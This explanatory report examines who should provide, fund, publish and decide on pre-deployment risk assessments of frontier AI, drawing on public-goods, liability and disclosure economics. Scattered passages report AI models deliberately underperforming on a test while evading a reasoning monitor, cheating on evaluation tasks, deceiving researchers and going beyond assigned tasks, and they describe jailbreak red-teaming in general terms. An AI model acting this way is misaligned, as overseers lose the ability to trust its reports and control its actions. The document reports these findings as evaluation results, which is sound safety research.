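# Public and private provision of pre-deployment risk assessment for advanced AI

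## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is and who can provide it

A pre-deployment risk assessment is an attempt to estimate, before an artificial intelligence (AI) model is released, whether it could cause severe harm. Such assessments mostly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. They focus mainly on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large harm, chiefly through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control over AI. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, usually does much of the work. Other private organisations and government agencies also do some of it, and people disagree about how much each should do, who should pay, and who should decide whether the model is released.

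The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. Private bodies include METR and Apollo Research. METR is a donation-funded nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access from them. Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter) that studies scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend.

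In 2023 a few AI developers began to publish policies that committed them to test for dangerous capabilities and to add protections if they found any. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had such a policy by December 2025, and nine of them set conditions for holding back a release. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

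### One model, from threat model to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The long account in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes it possible to follow the assessment from start to finish. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

A risk assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm, and by which steps. For cyberattack, OpenAI listed three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. It also considered a case with no malicious user, in which the model attacks on its own initiative. For biology, it distinguished novices trying to make a known pathogen from experts trying to make a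 new one.

This work takes little computing power, but it requires people who understand how weapons and attacks work. OpenAI brought in 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to prepare for future, more capable models. It showed its detailed biological scenarios to selected outsiders but keeps them from the public because it considers them an information hazard (true information that could cause harm if spread). OpenAI uses its threat model to set thresholds, which it labels High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattack if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

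Capability tests then measure how close the model comes. Some are like exams, such as the 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, supplied by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Human virologists averaged 22%, OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, and Astra scored 56%. Other tests are more like field trials. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely deployed web browser, a goal and up to 64 sub-agents, but didn't share their own ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

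Testers need unusual access for this. A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. On one set of 60 laboratory questions, where experts set the bar at 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. Assessors therefore often ask for a version that does not refuse. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters when a test draws on secret knowledge of weapons or attacks.

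The tests give a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompts or longer runs might reveal more. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately gotten wrong.

Testers next check the safeguards, which are the model's training to refuse, the filters that block its answers, and the monitoring of accounts. They play the attacker and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these defences. This takes a lot of computing power. One measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single A100-class chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning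 and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then took steps to block. Four private firms with narrower access found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The defences may have been good by then, or the firms may have seen too little to break them, and an outsider can't easily tell which. SecureBio found that the protected model refused 83% of the biological requests it should refuse.

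No formula converts these results into a level of risk, so an assessor has to judge it. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyberattack after tests that included the browser trial and a similar success against an operating system. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An assessor with a stricter definition of "hardened" might have placed the model at a lower level.

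METR (2026) had more trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also reported uncertain assessments. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents and the uncertainty they had created.

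Whoever makes the judgement needs the full record. At OpenAI, an internal report on the safeguards goes to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The public gets a summary without the details that might help an attacker. For Astra, the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Most users got Astra with its blocks in place, while vetted security professionals could apply for a more permissive configuration. OpenAI published the system card on the day of release, too late for an outside reader to object beforehand, and corrected or clarified parts of it later that month.

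At least one outside assessor, UK AISI, was short of time. It concluded that Astra had abilities that would let it evade monitoring, but could not finish its tests of the model acting as an agent. Apollo Research has a more basic objection to leaving tests until a model is finished. It argues that such tests could not have caught incidents such as the one in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

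### Three terms from economics

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep people from using. A published risk assessment is a public good, because a hospital and a bank can both read it without using it up, and it is hard to charge either of them for access. If the developer does not publish the assessment, it can exclude anyone it likes, so the assessment is not a public good.

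An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to shut down a water company, the households that lose their water are harmed by a sale they had no part in.

Information asymmetry exists when one side knows something important that the other cannot readily find out. Arguing for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote that developers know how they built and tested their models, while users, insurers and officials bear risks they have little ability to scrutinise. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) listed pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

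### Six tasks

The question of whether assessment should be public or private covers six tasks: setting the standard, paying, choosing the assessor, running the tests, publishing the results and deciding on release. "Assessor" here means whoever carries out the assessment, including the developer's own staff.

Road building shows how such tasks can be split between different organizations. A state transport department decides how wide a road should be and how much weight it must carry, pays for it out of taxes, and picks a contractor by tender. The contractor's crews lay the asphalt, an inspector checks it, and the department opens the road to traffic. The state provides the road, in the sense that it arranges and pays for it, while a private firm produces it. Checking the firm's work is a further task, called oversight, and the inspector may work for the state or for another firm.

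The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the classified cyber tests that Executive Order 14409 set up in the United States. Federally funded research centres run by universities and nonprofits would act as assessors, and government agencies would keep the final decision.

Public and private provision are already mixed. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, so some public money pays for private testing. Apollo Research (2026), by contrast, cited fast-growing market demand for its evaluations when it explained why it was becoming a company. METR also reviews assessments that it did not produce. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

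Testing can itself be divided between bodies that design the tests and bodies that run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. A body that helps design an assessment may therefore still need someone else's computers and model access to repeat it.

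An assessor that runs its own tests may still not be free to publish what it finds. METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

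### Four arrangements

Most existing and proposed schemes resemble one of the four arrangements below. In a developer-paid assessment, the developer chooses and pays an outside body. A licensed assessor is a private body with government approval to do the work. An assigned assessor is chosen for the developer by a public body or by lottery.

| Task | Self-assessment | Developer-paid assessor | Licensed or assigned assessor | Government tester |
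|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developer, within any legal minimum | Developer and assessor, by contract | Government, or a body it approves | Government |
| Paying | Developer | Developer | Developer, an industry levy or taxpayers | Taxpayers; the developer supplies the model |
| Choosing the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer from an approved list (licensed); public body or lottery (assigned) | Government; the developer must agree if testing is voluntary |
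| Running the tests | Developer's staff | Private assessor | Private assessor | Government staff |
| Publishing | Developer | Assessor or developer, as the contract allows | Whoever the rules name | Government, which may keep results secret |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the law gives someone else a veto | Developer, unless the law gives someone else a veto |

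The columns describe pure types, but one model can pass through several of them. OpenAI's own staff, private testers and UK AISI all assessed Astra, and OpenAI made the final decision. Testing by a public body does not guarantee that the results will be published. When the White House finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August 2026, an official gave no immediate details of how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The testing framework then stayed unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

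## Developers' incentives to find out how dangerous a model is

A developer has the model, the computers and the staff, so it can test the model before anyone else can. But it may spend too little on testing, for two economic reasons. A good test method benefits many people who did not pay for it, and the harm from a dangerous model would fall largely on people who neither built nor bought it.

### Who pays for a test method

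The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern mathematical form in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. A baker deciding whether to bake another loaf needs one buyer who values it at more than it costs, because only one household can eat it. Many people can use a public good at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what it is worth to all of them. If the good comes in larger or smaller amounts, the rule in money terms is to keep adding to it until

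b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c,

where each b is what one more unit is worth to one person, and c is what that unit costs.

Suppose a new method for testing whether models can help make biological weapons would cost $20m to develop and would be worth $5m to each of six parties, say four developers and two governments. Together they would gain $30m, so the method is worth building. But any party that built it alone would spend $20m to gain $5m. If all six split the cost, each would pay about $3.3m and end up about $1.7m better off. But a party that expects the other five to build the method anyway, at $4m each, does better to pay nothing and gain the full $5m. If all six reason this way, nobody builds it. Charging each party according to what it says the method is worth doesn't help, as Samuelson saw, because everyone then has a reason to understate the value.

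If one of the six valued the method at $25m, however, it would build the method alone and the other five would get it free. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that powerful states might play this role in AI safety, though they warn that states acting alone could also speed up the race between them.

The builder could also try to sell the method, and six buyers at $4m each would bring in $24m. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why such sales are difficult. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Anyone who does pay can pass on copies for next to nothing. Even if the method sells, a small developer to which it is worth only $1m will go without it, although giving that developer a copy would cost nothing.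 Arrow expected a market economy to invest too little in research for these reasons and because research is risky.

Security testing has the same difficulty. A firm that has found a new jailbreak cannot easily sell it after describing it to the developer. So developers hire testers in advance and have to judge them on their past work, much as Arrow thought a buyer might estimate the value of information from the average value of similar information in the past.

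*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that people can also spend too much on information. It imagines a community of identical people who own claims to next year's corn. Some claims pay out only if, for example, the year is wet, and the others only if it is dry. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can sell his worthless claims at the old price and buy good ones. The harvest is no larger, so his gain is his neighbours' loss. The community as a whole would pay nothing for the same news, because nobody could use it to increase the harvest. Public news becomes valuable if people can still change what they invest in as a result.

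The money a test would earn is a poor guide to whether it is worth running, because information about an AI model can be worth more or less to whoever obtains it than to society. An investor who learned a week early that a developer was about to shelve a model could profit by selling the developer's shares, but this would make nobody safer. A developer that paid for tests showing that its model is safer than a rival's might gain mainly the customers that the rival lost. By contrast, a finding that a model can break into water-treatment systems could be very valuable to the people who run those systems, but they may have no way to pay for the test.

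Only part of AI safety is a public good in the strict sense. Blomquist and colleagues count much safety knowledge as a public good, including test frameworks and research findings, because many people can use it at once and it tends to spread. Computing power, money and skilled staff don't qualify, since a chip that is running one test, for example, can't run another. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so a government may want to keep them from its competitors even though sharing them would make AI safer. Blomquist and colleagues also think that calling AI safety a public good could blur the responsibility of the few companies that build frontier models, and that firms might invest less in safety research if everyone expected them to give away the results.

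Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish problems that one breakthrough can solve from problems where everyone depends on the weakest link. Developing a test method is close to the first kind, since a single funder could supply one good method for everybody to use. Running the tests is closer to the second, because one developer that skips them can endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

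A developer can keep the results of its own risk assessments private, so free riding doesn't explain why it would skip them. If it tests too little, the more likely reason is that it would not bear most of the harm from a dangerous model.

### One release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer expects to earn B = $200m from a new model. The model has a p = 1% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause H = $10bn of harm. The developer would bear A = $500m of that through the courts and lost business. A test that always shows whether the model is dangerous costs C = $30m. The developer keeps its $200m even if harm follows, and for simplicity those earnings are the only benefit of release.

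| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $200m − 1% × $500m = $195m | $200m − 1% × $10bn = $100m |
| Test, and release only if safe | 99% × $200m = $198m | 99% × $200m = $198m |
| Value of the test | $3m | $98m |
| Value after paying $30m for it | −$27m | $68m |

The test makes a difference only if the model is dangerous, which has a 1% chance. In that case the developer gives up B and avoids A, so the test is worth p(A − B) = 1% × $300m = $3m to the developer. It is worth p(H − B) = 1% × $9.8bn = $98m to society. The developer would lose money by running the test, even though society would gain from it.

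The developer will pay for the test once p(A − B) is greater than C. Rearranged, that means

A > B + C/p = $200m + $30m/0.01 = $3.2bn.

So testing becomes worthwhile for the developer once it bears about a third of the $10bn. The threshold is lower if the developer already suspects a problem. At p = 10%, it would break even on the test with A still at $500m.

The developer in this example would also willingly pay for a perfect test if it cost less than $3m. Some real tests may well cost less than that. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 200,000 GPU-hours in the measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra would cost $400,000. Staff cost more, and so can delay. If the $200m comes in evenly over a year, each month of sales lost to testing costs nearly $17m.

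Real tests also raise false alarms, which can remove the developer's incentive to test. Suppose a test catches every dangerous model but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it flags the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 17% chance of being dangerous. A developer that releases a flagged model can expect to pay about $84m, which is less than the $200m it would earn. It would therefore release the model anyway, even though the expected harm to everyone is about $1.7bn. By Hirshleifer's principle that information "is of value only if it can affect action", the test would be worthless to the developer even if it were free.

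### Harm too large for the developer to pay

A developer's wealth limits how much it can be made to pay for harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analysed people and firms that could cause more damage than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount to a $100,000 judgment as to a $30,000 one. An electric utility worth $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose no more than $100m.

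In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes less care, or none if y is low enough. It is also too willing to start the dangerous activity. An AI developer in this position would test too little and would release models that it ought to hold back even after careful testing.

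The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful, because taking enough care frees them from liability completely. The effect would be small in the example above. A perfect test leaves no danger to be liable for, and if the test caught only half of the dangerous models, negligence would save the developer another 0.5% × $500m = $2.5m.

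Shavell's result has an exception. A firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident may spend too much on precautions, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can't happen when precautions only make an accident smaller, not less likely. The exception matters little when a test costs $30m and the company has $500m to lose.

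Some harms would be beyond any company's means, but the largest frontier developers could pay $10bn in damages, so they are not judgment-proof for a harm of that size. Even then, the victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attackers used and why its developer was to blame. If the developer puts the chance of having to pay the full $10bn at 20%, its expected bill in the event of harm is $2bn, which is still below the $3.2bn at which it would test. It would test only if it put the chance above 32%.

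Competition could weaken the incentive further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe caused by either rival harms both equally. A developer that waits would suffer just as much if its rival caused the catastrophe, so the harm, however large, doesn't affect its decision whether to wait. A developer in that position would have little use for a test, since a bad result would not stop it from going ahead. Tan finds that liability falling only on whoever caused the harm could restore the incentive to wait, and so could an agreement to share the winnings.

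The cancellation depends largely on Tan's assumption that the rival is already racing and will continue. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race begins, and a large enough danger can deter both from racing. Coming second is also far from worthless today, when several companies sell frontier models side by side. The cancellation is therefore a warning about an extreme kind of race that today's market only loosely resembles.

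Expert opinion broadly supports the idea that those who make decisions about AI risks are not those most exposed to them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate questions anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On a five-point scale, the 272 experts mostly rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 and the public's at only 2 or 3. They rated the public's vulnerability at 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, meaning that those who decide how much risk to take leave others to bear the consequences. They argue that a developer that slows down to make its model safer becomes less competitive, while society gets most of the benefit.

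These ratings are opinions and don't measure how much testing developers do. The same experts mostly rated developers' own vulnerability at 3 or 4, so by their account developers have quite a lot to lose from lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

### Customers, investors and insurers

Some of the pressure on developers comes from the people they do business with. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe four sources: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks. They argue that uncertainty about risk keeps large firms from adopting AI, so a developer that can reassure them should sell more. To keep up sales, some providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. Such a promise gives a company a strong reason to find out what its model might do.

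This kind of demand covers some dangers much better than others. A bank wants to know whether a model will delete its files or leak its customers' data, but it has less commercial reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, because an epidemic would hurt the bank just as much if it had bought a different model. Investors overlook similar dangers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and point out that the return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

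An insurer that had to pay for harm to outsiders would want to know how likely that harm was. In the worked example, an insurer covering the full $10bn at a fair price would charge 1% × $10bn = $100m for an untested model and nothing for a model that had passed the perfect test. A developer that had to buy this cover would make $200m − $100m = $100m without testing, or $198m − $30m = $168m with testing. Testing would now raise the developer's profit by $68m, which equals society's gain from testing.

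But the developer would not choose to buy the policy, because its own expected loss is only 1% × $500m = $5m. The other $95m of the premium would go towards losses it would never have to pay. Shavell made the same point about the person with $30,000. If that person bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards other people's losses. A large market for this insurance would therefore probably need a law making it compulsory.

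Compulsory insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. If the insurer can't tell which developers have tested their models, it has to charge them all the same, and a fully insured developer then has nothing to gain from a test. Shavell gave the example of a utility with $200m of its own and a compulsory $1bn policy. It might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. Arrow had described the same weakness in fire insurance, which makes owners less careful about fire. So compulsory cover would work only if insurers could get assessments they trusted, and insurers would have good reason to pay for those assessments.

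A later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004), considered another remedy, letting only firms with enough assets take part. This can shut out firms that ought to be allowed in. A rule that developers must own $10bn would exclude a startup able and willing to pay for the $100m of harm its model could be expected to cause. Shavell also considered regulating safety directly, which raises the question of who should have the power to stop a release.

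An insurer would also have to estimate p and H, which the example assumes. Insurers price many risks from records of past losses. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. It proposes a regularly repeated process in which one team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes and an independent team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each.

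American terrorism insurance provides a precedent for part of this. For a 2024 data collection, larger insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered. An AI catastrophe might not have a specific location like this. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures across whole industries, and an insurer might face all the claims at once. The Atlanta exercise was also compulsory, which suggests that insurers may not produce such estimates unprompted.

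### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Gray Swan tracker

OpenAI tested a model for dangers and then held it back, although the worked example suggests that a developer would rather not look for dangers and might release a dangerous model even if it found some. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

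OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that a developer's own tests can change what it releases, but it doesn't show that private incentives are strong enough for every danger. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a problem for paying customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep it off the market. OpenAI also gave up less than a whole product, since it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The law may also have influenced the decision, because California's Senate Bill 53 holds large developers to their safety frameworks. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is harder to explain by the risk of customer complaints, because the worry there was about attacks on other people's systems.

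Private firms also sometimes provide test results as a public good. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests for free. It covered 25 scenarios in which AI agents could cheat on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

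Hirshleifer argued that an inventor can profit from information without selling it. Eli Whitney, for example, made little from his patent on the cotton gin but could have speculated on cotton or on the land that grew it. Similarly, a security firm that publishes striking results may attract clients for its other work. That income could pay for a tracker, but it would be a less dependable way to fund a $20m test method or tests whose details are too dangerous to publish.

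The tracker also came out after GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had gone on sale, too late to influence either release, but it could affect later ones. A developer that expects a public ranking soon after launch has more to lose from releasing a bad model, and so more reason to test it first, at least for the faults the ranking covers.

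## What developers disclose voluntarily and what a duty to disclose changes

Some economic theory suggests that nearly all developers would publish their test results without a law requiring it, but only under conditions that the market for AI models mostly doesn't meet. Under those conditions, developers would publish because customers would assume the worst about any that didn't.

### Unraveling

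Suppose three developers have each tested a new model. If customers knew the results, they would spend $90m a year on the low-risk model, $60m on the medium-risk one and $30m on the high-risk one. If nobody publishes, customers can't tell the models apart, so they spend the average, $60m, on each. The low-risk developer can then gain $30m by publishing, so it does. Customers now know that the two silent developers have the medium-risk and high-risk models, so they spend only $45m on each. The medium-risk developer can gain $15m by publishing, so it does too. Customers then know that the last silent developer has the high-risk model, so it earns $30m whether it publishes or not.

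Economists call this process unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981. It happens only if customers can check the results, since otherwise the high-risk developer would claim that its model was safe. Publishing must also be cheap, and customers must know that each developer has results and care enough about them to spend less on a model whose developer doesn't publish them.

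AI test results are hard to check because outsiders can't repeat tests that need a version of the model without safeguards, and because developers use different methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods are the best available. Two developers can therefore both report a low risk and mean different things by it. Developers also choose how much detail to give. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer that says its model falls below a danger threshold it set itself is reporting a pass/fail result.

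### When customers can't tell who has tested

Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding bad results or has no results. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that such uncertainty is enough to prevent full voluntary disclosure.

Suppose every model has a safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), and customers' spending on a model is $100m times the score they expect it to have. Each developer has tested its model with probability q. A developer that hasn't tested has no score to publish and can't prove that it hasn't tested.

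Let x be the score that customers expect from a silent developer. Developers that have tested will publish any score above x and keep quiet about any score below it. So the silent group has two parts. Developers that never tested make up a share 1 − q of the whole market and have an average score of ½. Developers that tested and are hiding the result make up a share qx and have an average score of x/2. Customers expect the average of the whole silent group:

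x = [(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] / [(1 − q) + qx].

Multiplying out gives

qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0.

If half of developers have tested, x is about 0.41. A developer whose model scored 0.1 then earns about $41m by keeping quiet, compared with $10m if it publishes. Customers know that about 29% of silent developers are hiding bad results but can't tell which ones, so they spend less on all of them, including those that never tested.

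As testing becomes more common, it gets harder for developers to hide bad results. When 90% of developers test (q = 0.9), the worst 24% of those that tested stay silent (x = 0.24). Even when 99% test, about 9% of those that tested still stay silent.

For the largest AI developers and the best-known dangers, q is probably close to 1, because these companies have published policies that commit them to testing. It is probably lower for newer or more specific questions, such as whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research. If a system card reports no result on such a question, a reader can't easily tell whether anyone tested for it.

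### Publishing costs and indifferent customers

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the cost of disclosure can also stop the unraveling. Suppose every developer tests, and customers know it, but publishing costs $10m in staff time and in what rivals learn from the results. A developer with score x would earn $100m × x − $10m by publishing. It would earn $50m × x by staying silent along with everyone who scored lower. These amounts are equal at x = 0.2, so the worst fifth of developers publish nothing.

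The problem is much worse if customers don't care about the danger, and they may care little about a catastrophe because most of its victims would not be customers. Suppose customers would spend only $20m more on the safest model than on the most dangerous one. If no developer publishes its risk assessment, customers treat each model as average, so even the safest developer can gain only $10m by publishing. That just covers the cost, so no developer has a reason to publish first.

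Developers publish a good deal about biological weapons, as the system card for GPT-6 Astra shows. They are presumably writing not only for customers but also for others, such as governments, investors and the scientists they hope to hire. These other readers can put pressure on a developer that publishes nothing, but less predictably than customers who buy elsewhere.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

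A law that makes developers publish whatever they find gives them a reason not to look for risks, because they can only publish results they have.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, called their version of this result paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In their model, testing is free. Without a disclosure law, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, because they don't believe it would pass up a free test, so the seller tests and publishes. With a law that sellers obey, buyers can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, so a seller can skip the test without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

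The same thing happens in the example with q = 0.5. Without a duty to disclose, a developer that doesn't test earns $41.4m. One that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it earns $58.6m on average, and the test is worth $17.2m to it. If a law makes developers publish every result, customers will spend $50m on a silent developer's model, because they know it hasn't tested. A developer that tests will also earn $50m on average, because it has to publish bad scores as well as good ones. The test is then worth nothing to the developer, so it won't pay for one.

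Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994 observed that firms have more reason to acquire information if they can keep it to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked whether this could make a disclosure law harmful overall. In their model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing is still worth something to them under a duty to disclose, but less than under voluntary disclosure. They found that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose makes firms reveal bad results they would otherwise hide but also leads them to test less, so fewer good results are published.

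This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for catastrophic risk. Good news about a toaster is useful because more people can safely buy one, but for a model that might help make biological weapons, bad news is more useful because governments could prepare for it. However, discouraging tests could also cause harm that Polinsky and Shavell's basic model leaves out. Firms in that model can't use what they learn to make their products safer, whereas an AI developer that finds a danger can add safeguards or hold the model back, even if it never publishes the result.

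Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose makes no difference if firms have to pay for all the harm they cause. Consumers then don't need to worry about the risk, because the firm will compensate them. AI developers are unlikely to face liability this complete, for the reasons given in the previous section.

A more direct solution is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products withstand a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

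Some firms will also break a disclosure rule if they expect to get away with it. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a government agency that sometimes catches a firm hiding a bad result and fines it. In the model, stricter enforcement reduced hiding but also reduced testing. One reason is that the public trusts a product more if inspectors have looked for problems and found none, so a firm that hasn't tested its product has less to gain from doing so. Dahm and colleagues concluded that the best fine might be below the maximum, although enforcement often did more good than harm in their examples.

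In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It later came out that Merck had failed to warn of these dangers sooner. A 2007 US law then required companies to report basic trial results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to do so. Drug companies can't avoid bad results by running no trials, because they need trials to get new drugs approved. AI developers need no such approval to sell their models in the United States.

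### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. The bill treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in property damage, through weapons, unsupervised AI conduct such as a cyberattack, or loss of control.

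New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions and much of the same wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). For large developers, the two laws compare as follows.

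| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | How the developer "approaches" thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and other topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics |
| Published by the day of release | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments done under the framework, their results and the extent of outside involvement | The same |
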